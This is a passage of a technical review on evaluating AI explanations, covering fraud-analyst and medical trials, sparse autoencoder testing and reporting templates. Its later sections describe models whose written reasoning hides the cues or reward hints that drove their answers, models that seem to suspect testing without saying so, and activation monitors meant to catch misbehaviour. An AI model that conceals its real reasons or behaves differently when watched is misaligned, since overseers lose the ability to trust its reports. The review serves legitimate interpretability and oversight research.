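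The analysts felt more confident with explanations. They reported being sure of their decision for 12% of orders with the data alone and 24% with the score, and adding explanations raised this by more than 10 points. Random and irrelevant explanations made them less confident than the real ones did, so they could evidently tell the difference. In a survey, they would have correctly ranked the real explanations above the placebos, but the real ones didn't lead to better decisions.

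The decision times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order. Escalations therefore account for about 35 of the 79 seconds in the first condition and 13 of the 51 seconds in the second. Most of the time that the score saved came from fewer escalations, and the size of that saving depends on the assumed ten minutes.

Without the penalty, the analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 to 49 with the real explanations and 49 to 53 with the placebos. The slowdown is smaller but doesn't disappear. It probably comes from having six more lines to read, since the analysts took at least as long with the placebos, whose lines were meaningless.

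### Why the two trials disagree

The published error rates can help check whether the first trial went wrong because it measured accuracy and included too many fraudulent orders. The last two columns of this table apply the 2021 error rates to orders of equal value, 15% of them fraudulent, to estimate what would have happened at the normal fraud rate.

| Condition in 2021 | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
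|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 77% | 11.6% |
| Model score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 72% | 13.8% |
| SHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 79% | 11.5% |
| TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 78% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 80% | 11.7% |

All three explainers still do better than the score alone on both measures, so changing the fraud rate and the formula is not enough to reverse the result. The analysts must also have decided differently, or the order values must have had a large effect.

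The biggest change was in the comparison condition, where analysts had only the score to help them. They caught 25% of the fraud in 2021 and 49% in the later trial, a difference too large to be due to chance alone. Explanations looked useful in 2021 partly because the analysts did so badly without them.

Results may have improved because the analysts had more experience of the experiment, approached the task differently when fraud was rarer, or could escalate difficult orders. Amarasinghe and colleagues also assumed that the analysts' senior colleagues always decided escalated orders correctly, which could have raised the figures. These changes all happened at once, so we can't tell from the two trials which mattered most.

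The later trial also provided less evidence about fraud than its size suggests. At a 15% fraud rate, 500 orders include only about 75 fraudulent ones, compared with about 100 or 150 per condition in 2021. With so few, the share of fraud caught has to differ by about 16 percentage points between two conditions to be significant at the usual 5% level. The analysts caught about 10 points less fraud with explanations than with the score alone, which could be a real loss or chance. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that the explanations helped much, but it doesn't show whether they did harm.

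The order of the conditions is another problem. The analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Practice may have made them faster by the time they saw the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may also have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations before they reached the placebos. Statistical models that adjusted for the analyst and the transaction's value gave similar results for decision times, but they can't separate the effect of a condition from the effect of its timing. Mixing the conditions randomly within each session would have avoided this, but the analysts would have had to switch between displays.

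Three analysts are too few to represent fraud analysts in general, but they were everyone available for this work at the retailer, so the trial covered the whole team whose decisions it was meant to improve. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reports that these analysts had to take time away from their regular work to participate. Larger trials are hard to arrange for the same reason.

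The result is still useful to the retailer, which has no good reason to add these six-line lists to the analysts' screens, since they take time to read and show no sign of reducing losses. A developer who wants to improve the explanations learns much less, because the trial tested only the complete system. The explainers may have named the wrong features, the list may have been a poor way to present them, or the model's score may not have been worth explaining. Testing the parts separately, as Sokol and Vogt propose, could help distinguish these possibilities.

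In interviews after the trial, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that they could find the relevant information faster. A system that did this might save time even if the importance scores stayed the same.

### How much an explanation could help at best

A disappointing trial may also mean there was little to gain from explanations. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose estimating their largest possible benefit before testing them with people.

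Their method treats the task as a decision under uncertainty. The researcher has to specify the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, and a score for each combination. For an analyst who can't escalate, the actions are to approve or decline, the unknown fact is whether the order is fraudulent, and the score is the revenue. An ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with fraud would then earn, on average,

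$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where $V$ is the available information, $a$ the action, $s$ the unknown fact and $u$ the score. Guo and colleagues use this to define three quantities:

$$\Delta_{\text{best}} = R_X - R_\varnothing, \qquad \Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_X - R_{A}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{behav}} = B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$$

The first is how much the ideal decision-maker gains from seeing the details of each case, $X$, instead of treating every case alike. The second is how much of that gain is missing from the decisions $A$ that people make without explanations. The third, which a trial measures, is the difference between people's average results with and without explanations.

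Suppose there are 100 orders worth $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and mistakes cost what they did in the fraud trial. Approving everything loses 15 × $300 = $4,500, which is less than declining everything would lose. Now suppose the best possible use of the order data would identify 30 suspicious orders, 12 of them fraudulent, and leave three frauds among the other 70. Declining the suspicious orders and approving the rest would lose 18 × $80 + 3 × $300 = $2,340. The best-case benefit of using the data is therefore $4,500 − $2,340 = $2,160.

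If, without explanations, the analysts decline 20 orders, eight of them fraudulent, they lose $3,060: 12 legitimate orders declined at $80 each and 7 fraudulent orders approved at $300 each. An explanation that helps them use the order data better can save at most $720 of that. If a trial found that explanations reduced the loss to $2,900, the $160 saved would be 22% of what was possible. Without the $720 figure, it would be hard to tell whether the saving was small because the explanation was poor or because the analysts had little left to gain.

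Guo and colleagues also prove that the ideal decision-maker gets no benefit from an explanation calculated only from the case's data and the model's prediction, because the ideal decision-maker already uses everything relevant in both. Such an explanation can still help real people, who overlook things, but it can't help them do better than the best possible use of the data allows. If people know something that the data omit, such as how a patient looks, the calculation has to include their decisions as a source of information.

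This may be especially relevant to fraud review, where analysts mainly see orders with middling scores. Within that group, the score may do little to distinguish fraudulent orders from legitimate ones. A list of reasons for a score of 560 could be completely faithful and still not help an analyst decide. Calculating the best-case benefit for these orders would show whether the rest of the data contained enough information for better decisions.

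Guo and colleagues tested their method on two earlier experiments. In one, people had to identify fake hotel reviews, which they did badly on their own. Heatmaps of important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by more than 2 points. Guo and colleagues found that these explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using, and concluded that their method would have predicted the poor result.

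That conclusion is stronger than the upper bound justifies. They acknowledge that an explanation with little information can still help by directing people to something useful in the data. In the hotel experiment, even highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, which was most of the improvement seen with real heatmaps. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. The calculation is more reliable for ruling out tasks where nobody could improve much than for predicting which explanation will work.

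In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark*, Hullman recommends checking the best-case benefit first, then how much people are missing, before running a trial and comparing its result with both figures. The method requires a definition of a good decision, but Hullman acknowledges that explanations may also have value when that definition is wrong or incomplete. For example, a surgeon might reasonably ignore a recommendation after learning that it is based on a factor they consider irrelevant.

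### Recent trials in medicine

Explanations have a poor overall record of helping people make decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, covering 370 measured effects, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI. Some recent medical experiments have been more encouraging, but they tested doctors on stored cases rather than during normal care.

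In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each saw 16 images with the AI's diagnosis, and later saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

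The explanations were more specialised than the lists of features in the fraud trials. Chanda and colleagues had trained the system on dermatologists' annotations, so it could name a recognised sign of melanoma and show where that sign appeared in the image. It displayed only its highest-confidence explanation. This resembles Amarasinghe and colleagues' recommendation to design explanations for a specific job instead of using general-purpose explainers.

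But the improvement amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same images again, as with the students who saw LIME's explanations of wolves and huskies. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a second look could help even if they didn't remember the first clearly. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much the second look helped. The dermatologists also knew nothing about the patients, and half of the images showed melanomas, far more than in a normal clinic.

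In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to different groups, which avoided the problem of repeated images. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040). Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications were not significantly more accurate than those who worked without AI.

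But the step-by-step version also gave better advice, with the right diagnosis in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the plain version. The step-by-step explanations still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all versions were right or all were wrong, however, the explanations had no significant effect. They note that this excludes cases where the AI's help could have made the most difference.

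Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step explanations helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When the list's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. They followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain version. The advantage of the explanations over the plain version therefore seems to come mainly from better advice and radiologists' greater willingness to follow it when it was right.

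Other trials have found smaller effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

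*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a system that a hospital in China was already using to recommend insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patient records without AI, with the system's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus an explanation. The improvement in their decisions was slight and not statistically significant. With so few clinicians, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

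All these experiments compare AI predictions shown with explanations to predictions shown alone, which some earlier experiments did not do. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 trial in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with an AI system's predictions and explanations than without either, but no condition provided the predictions alone. The trial was therefore good evidence that the system as a whole helped, but not that the explanations contributed.

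*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) recommends that future trials also compare predictions with explanations to predictions with both explanations and a statement of uncertainty. It recommends recording when doctors override the AI, which would help researchers find out whether an explanation makes doctors better at rejecting wrong advice or just more likely to accept all advice.

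### Testing again when the data change

Even a good trial tests a system only at a particular time. The orders in the fraud trials date from late 2019, and fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. Researchers use the term concept drift for such changes in the data or in what the data predict. Stefanowski warns that drift can make explanations outdated or misleading, and that existing measures of explanation quality mostly assess explanations at a single moment.

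A change in the fraud rate alone could reverse the result of a trial. In the later fraud trial, the analysts caught 49.3% of the fraud and declined 12% of legitimate orders with the score alone. With LIME, they caught 38.7% and declined 8%. If these rates stay the same and all orders have equal value, regret at a 15% fraud rate is slightly higher with LIME (9.7% against 9.1%). At a 5% fraud rate, regret would be lower with LIME (4.0% against 4.4%), because avoiding false alarms would matter more than catching fraud. At 30%, it would be clearly higher with LIME (21.3% against 18.7%).

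The retailer could update this calculation every month without involving the analysts, as long as they kept making the same kinds of mistakes. It would need a new trial if fraudsters' new tactics made familiar warning signs unreliable, because the analysts might then respond differently to the same explanation.

Explanations can also help detect drift. Stefanowski describes a method that groups similar cases, finds a change that would alter the model's decision for the whole group, and repeats this as new data arrive. Suppose a group of declined orders would once have passed if the delivery address had matched the billing address, but now would pass only if the account were older. The method treats each of these changes as a vector, with one dimension per feature, and measures the angle between them. A large angle suggests that the model's decision boundary has shifted in the area around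 that group.

A retailer could use such a signal to decide when to repeat its tests. It could start with the algorithmic tests that take little effort, such as checking whether the explanations still match the updated model, and run another trial with the analysts only if the explanations pass.

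## Testing explanations of language models

Many explanations that researchers now study describe what happens inside a large language model, instead of scoring the parts of its input. Sokol and Vogt illustrated their proposal with surrogate explainers such as LIME, so applying it to these explanations goes beyond their examples. Testing each part suits these explanations well, because the most widely used method for producing them is a sequence of separate steps.

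A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the model represents a token as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites these activations as a sum:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, and each $d_i$ is a direction that the SAE has learned. The number $f_i(h)$ measures how active direction $i$ is, and it is zero for most directions on any one token. In the loan example, a feature was part of the model's input, such as income. Researchers also call each of these directions a feature, although it is part of the model's internal activity.

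To explain a model with an SAE, researchers usually go through four steps:

1. Train the SAE on the model's activations.
2. Have a language model label each feature after reading text in which the feature is active.
3. Score each label by whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active.
4. Use the features to detect or steer the model's behaviour.

### Learning the features

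Training minimises reconstruction error while penalising feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once. Researchers usually test the result by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. They also use sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can recognise a topic from a handful of features.

An SAE can do well on these tests even if it has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which one part kept its random starting values. With five features per topic, these versions trailed the trained SAEs by only 3–8% on sparse probing. In another version, training could move the directions only slightly from their random starting points. That version reconstructed activations about as well as the fully trained SAEs, and sometimes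 better. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions match anything the language model uses.

The penalty on activity can also cause feature absorption. *DECODE* (2026) describes this as when a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature is active instead. Suppose the activations for "Paris" are the sum of a "city" direction and a "Paris" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. If the Paris feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activations by itself with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty favours the second solution, which leaves a "city" feature that is active for every city except Paris.

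The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so it can't reveal the exception. A test of the label would probably miss it too, because few of the sampled texts would mention Paris.

### Labelling them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open-source pipeline that uses language models to write the labels and test them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), researchers used the pipeline on 540 features. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 the 40 text excerpts in which it was most active. Writing the labels cost about $5 and scoring them about $45. At the same price per feature, a million features would cost roughly $93,000.

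Labels based only on the strongest examples can be too narrow. If a feature is active for all French text but most active for French recipes, the labelling model may call it "cooking". Sparse probing can't detect this mistake because it never uses the label. Showing the labelling model more text doesn't always help, since *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites evidence that more context can make labels vaguer.

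The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guards against several of these problems. The labelling model receives up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, each write labels and test the other's on separate articles. The test includes harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. In the earlier example, the Paris feature points partly in the "city" direction, so these cases might well include Paris.

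### Scoring the labels

One way to score a label is to have a language model simulate the feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which GPT-4 writes a label from five excerpts. GPT-3.5 then uses the label to predict how active the feature is on each token of ten other excerpts, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual activity. The procedure skips any feature whose activity varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 excerpts, so the average score leaves out the rarest features.

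In a simpler version, the scoring model only judges whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, it judges 14 excerpts of 21 tokens each (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). Four are chosen because the feature is active in them, and the other ten are drawn at random from the text. If the feature is inactive in all ten, a model that always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time. If one excerpt in 5,000 mentions Paris, the chance that at least one of the ten random excerpts does is about 0.2%.

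The way researchers cut the excerpts can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a label and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks fit the label. On Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features, the excerpts that activated a feature in a stored run were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activity, so the peak was always on the ninth token. A scoring model could use that position to judge the marks without reading the label.

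In a preregistered test, one scorer's results varied with how the excerpts had been cut. But the test didn't show that this changed which features scored best, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. So the problem may inflate scores without making comparisons between features useless.

A tester could measure such effects with a placebo, by giving the scoring model a label from a different feature. If the right labels scored 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.70, the content of the labels would account for only 0.10 of the score. Neither reconstruction nor probing would reveal this problem, because it is in the scoring.

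### Detecting and steering behaviour

A feature can score well when its label is tested and still raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a bank wants to flag messages in which customers ask its chatbot for help with fraud, and it finds a feature labelled "fraud". In a test on equal numbers of fraudulent and harmless messages, the feature classifies 95% of each correctly. If only one real message in 1,000 is about fraud, then in a million messages the feature will catch 950 of the 1,000 fraud requests but also flag 49,950 harmless messages. Fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

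The bank should also compare the feature with a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations using labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on many datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels. SAE features sometimes did better than simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

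SAEs still have one advantage over probes, which can only find what somebody has thought to look for. An investigator who doesn't know why a model misbehaves might learn something from an unexpected feature. A better test for that use would be whether investigators with an SAE find the cause of a planted fault more often than those without one.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and see how the output changes. A label can predict perfectly when a feature is active and still be wrong about how steering with it changes the output. For example, a feature that is active on questions might make the model more likely to begin a list. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares label scores with steering results for 90 SAEs and finds a rank correlation of only about 0.3. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, asking for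 the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better than steering with SAE features.

Some newer work explains what text activates a feature separately from what the feature does to the output. The method in *From Input to Output* (2026) produces a hypothesis about each, and a language model then rates the evidence for a connection between them from 1 to 5. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary note on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model. If that works reliably, researchers could rule out many features before running any steering tests.

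### Convincing findings in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining networks share a statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

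The paper reproduces this with BERT, an older language model, with all its weights set to random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and summarised each layer's activations as a set of components. Several components were significantly correlated with whether a review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. Testing 600 unrelated components at the usual 5% level would produce about 30 significant correlations by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove most of these.

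A probe trained on the random network's activations was also more accurate than chance. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this result, because a random network still receives real text. Every word gets its own random list of numbers, so reviews that contain "awful" produce systematically different activations from reviews that don't, and a probe can learn to use that difference. The probe's accuracy shows that the activations hold information about the reviews, but not that the network understands sentiment.

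SAE labels have the same weakness. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* cites 2026 findings that SAEs trained on random language models get label scores close to those of SAEs trained on real ones. The labels for the random models may even be correct. "River" is a good label for a feature that is active on the word "river", but in a random network that feature reflects the text and not anything the network has learned.

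*The Dead Salmons* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher should report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives, such as the hypothesis that a random network would have produced the same finding. For a probe, the test could work like this:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Randomise the network's weights, train a new probe and record its accuracy.
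3. Repeat step 2 for $N$ random networks.
4. Count the random networks on which the probe did at least as well as on the real one.

If that count is $c$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + N}$$

Suppose the probe is 80% accurate on the real network, while on 99 random networks it averages 65% and never exceeds 70%. Then $p$ = 1/100, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance. But training the network accounts for only 15 of the 30 points by which the probe beats guessing. When the researchers applied this kind of test to probes, some findings disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

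This resembles the 2018 randomisation check for heatmaps, but it compares the size of a finding rather than only checking whether the explanation changes. Randomising a single block of the network tests whether the finding depends on that block, and comparison with a partly trained network can show when in training the finding appeared.

Passing the test is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges. A probe may do better on the trained model than on every random network because training made sentiment easier to read from the activations, even if the model never uses that information. Several incompatible explanations may also pass. Methods that only predict or correlate often fail to rule out enough explanations, and the paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation, such as only simple ones.

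Experiments that change the network's activations can miss a pathway that produces an output, because other pathways may be able to produce the same output. Switching off only one then has no effect, as with "great" and "superb" in the film review, so researchers need to test combinations of changes.

To make such assumptions explicit, *The Dead Salmons* describes every explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about the network. The researcher has to choose which questions to ask ($\mu$), which explanations to allow ($\mathcal{E}$) and how to measure errors ($D$). The best explanation is then the one with the smallest average error:

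$$\hat{e} = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D\bigl(e(q),\, q(\mathfrak{C})\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network $\mathfrak{C}$, and $e(q)$ is the explanation's answer. LIME fits this description. Its questions are what the model outputs for variants of one input, its allowed explanations are short weighted sums, and its error measure is squared error. The framework therefore connects the newer methods with the surrogate explainers that Sokol and Vogt discussed, but researchers still have to decide which questions are worth asking.

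### Attributions for generated text

Researchers also use feature attributions, which score each input word by its effect on the next word the model writes. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can test these scores, but removing whole sets of words produces strange inputs. A softer version of these tests blanks out words at random and keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word scored 0.9 is kept nine times out of ten.

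Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be how far the model's probabilities for the next word move when the test is more likely to keep high-scoring words. Let $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the same distance when it is more likely to remove them, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every word is blank. The two measures are then

$$\text{Soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

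Higher is better for both. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that an attribution can do well just by giving every word a high score. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words the same way, but the sufficiency test keeps an average of 1.8 words for the first method and 1.26 for the second. The first method has an advantage because the model receives more of the text.

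Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that their average equals a target. They repeat the test for a range of targets. With a target of 0.6, the first method's scores stay the same and the second's become their square roots, which are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The difference between the methods disappears, as it should if only the ranking matters.

They tested several explainers on Llama and Mistral models. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected comprehensiveness measure, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction equalises the expected number of words but not the information in them, so keeping "not" counts the same as keeping "the". It also can't raise a score of zero, so an attribution that scores most words zero can't reach a high target. Even so, a comparison without the correction could easily favour the wrong method.

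### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this reasoning as text, just as it generates the answer, so the reasoning may be an incomplete explanation that omits what led to the answer. *The Dead Salmons* cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) as evidence that such reasoning is often unfaithful. Their experiments illustrate the two main kinds of test.

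Turpin and colleagues added a cue to the prompt and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong, but hardly ever gave the pattern as a reason. Across the cues they tried, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

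Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. The results varied a great deal between tasks.

Passing the first test doesn't show that a model's reasoning is complete, because the reasoning may mention one planted cue and omit others that the model used. The second test can wrongly suggest that a model ignores its reasoning, because a model that corrects an inserted mistake will give the same answer while still relying on that reasoning.

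*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a hint to its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They caution that this behaviour depended heavily on the exact prompt.

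Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

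### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic has developed tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consists of two language models. The first writes a description of a list of activations, and the second reconstructs the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both models to make the reconstruction more accurate. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

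A description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true, because the two models could in principle develop a private code that means something different from what people read. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

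They also checked claims about the text the model was reading, and a substantial share were false. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved, so a tester who looked only at reconstruction would have missed the problem.

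Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to find cases where Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect it was being tested but didn't say so. An automated grader labeled which descriptions showed this suspicion, and its labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. This shows that the grader labels descriptions much as the researchers do, but not that the descriptions are right about the model.

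Changing the situation gives better evidence. Signs that the model suspected a test were more common in tests than in real use, and rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations. The descriptions may therefore sometimes reflect the topic of a conversation rather than a belief that it is a test.

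The tool has been useful in investigations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In a separate test, AI agents with the tool were better than agents using other methods at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model could probably answer simpler questions about a text's content well just by reading it.

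In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Descriptions would have to be more reliable for monitoring than for investigations. An investigator can catch a false description by checking the training data or using another method, but a monitor has to assess huge numbers of conversations with little human help. To show that a monitor based on such descriptions works, Anthropic would need to measure how many real incidents it catches that the model's outputs and written reasoning don't reveal, and how many false alarms it raises at realistic rates of misbehaviour.

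## Reporting an evaluation, and what published ones leave out

Anthropic published the false claims its natural language autoencoder produced along with its successes, so readers can judge how far to trust the tool. Many evaluations of explanations give readers much less information, such as a single score and a few attractive heatmaps.

### What a report should contain

A report should start with a claim that an experiment could prove wrong. For example, "Applicants who read the letter can pick the change that would raise their score most" is testable, while "Our letters help applicants" is too vague. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends that developers state which action they expect an explanation to prompt, then check whether users take it.

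The report should also name the users and their task, since people in the nutrition experiments preferred different explanations on different tasks. It should list which parts of the system the developers tested separately, so readers can tell where a fault might be. For each metric, it should give the settings, such as the replacement value and the number of samples, because these can change which explainer scores best. It should describe the comparison groups, including any placebo, and state when and how often the explainer failed.

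### Three templates

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a short form for researchers who introduce a new metric. They based it on model cards, which describe what a machine-learning model does and how well. They reviewed eleven surveys and found five recurring problems: researchers introduce metrics without naming the quality they measure, omit the conditions under which the results hold, rarely check how sensitive the metric is, seldom discuss disagreements between metrics, and often publish no code. The card has a field for each of these problems and another for "gaming risk", meaning how an explainer could score well without being better.

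Lago and colleagues designed a card for medical imaging that describes an explainer rather than a metric. Half of the card covers the method, its audience and task, its known failures and the design of the validation. The other half gives results on consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) offers a five-point checklist for research papers. A good paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, describes a concrete use, and tests the explanations with people in the intended setting.

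| What a reader needs | Evaluation card (metrics) | Medical imaging card (explainers) | Checklist (papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Quality the metric measures | No separate field | Yes, and it must be refutable |
| User and task | Model and data type, but no user | Yes | Yes |
| Parts tested separately | No | No | No |
| Metric settings | Under "assumptions" | Under "validation setting" | No |
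| Comparison groups | No | Suggested for usefulness | No |
| Failures | Yes, with gaming risk | Yes | No |

Sokol and Vogt's main proposal is to test an explainer's parts separately, but none of the three templates has a field for those tests. A bank would have to combine the templates and add that field itself.

The evaluation card also needs a field for whether a higher or lower score is better. Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in a card for the area under the deletion curve, where a smaller area normally means a better explanation. They warn that an explainer could get a "high" score by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look so strange that the model's confidence collapses, but this collapse would make the area small. They also warn that redundant features can make the score "artificially low", but these features would keep the model's confidence up and the area large. Both warnings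 make sense only if a higher score is better, and they never state that on the card.

The medical imaging framework has a more serious problem with the order of its tests. Lago and colleagues recommend checking consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, and running user studies only on explainers that pass all three. The COVID-19 heatmap that highlighted the lettering on the X-ray would have failed the plausibility test, although it correctly showed what the network relied on. The procedure could also discard an explanation that Lago and colleagues describe, which exposes a flawed classifier by highlighting patient information in the background. Testing fidelity before plausibility, and treating low plausibility as a reason to investigate, would avoid this.

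They also leave developers to decide what counts as a pass. Their case study compared two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms but didn't test usefulness, which would have required medical professionals.

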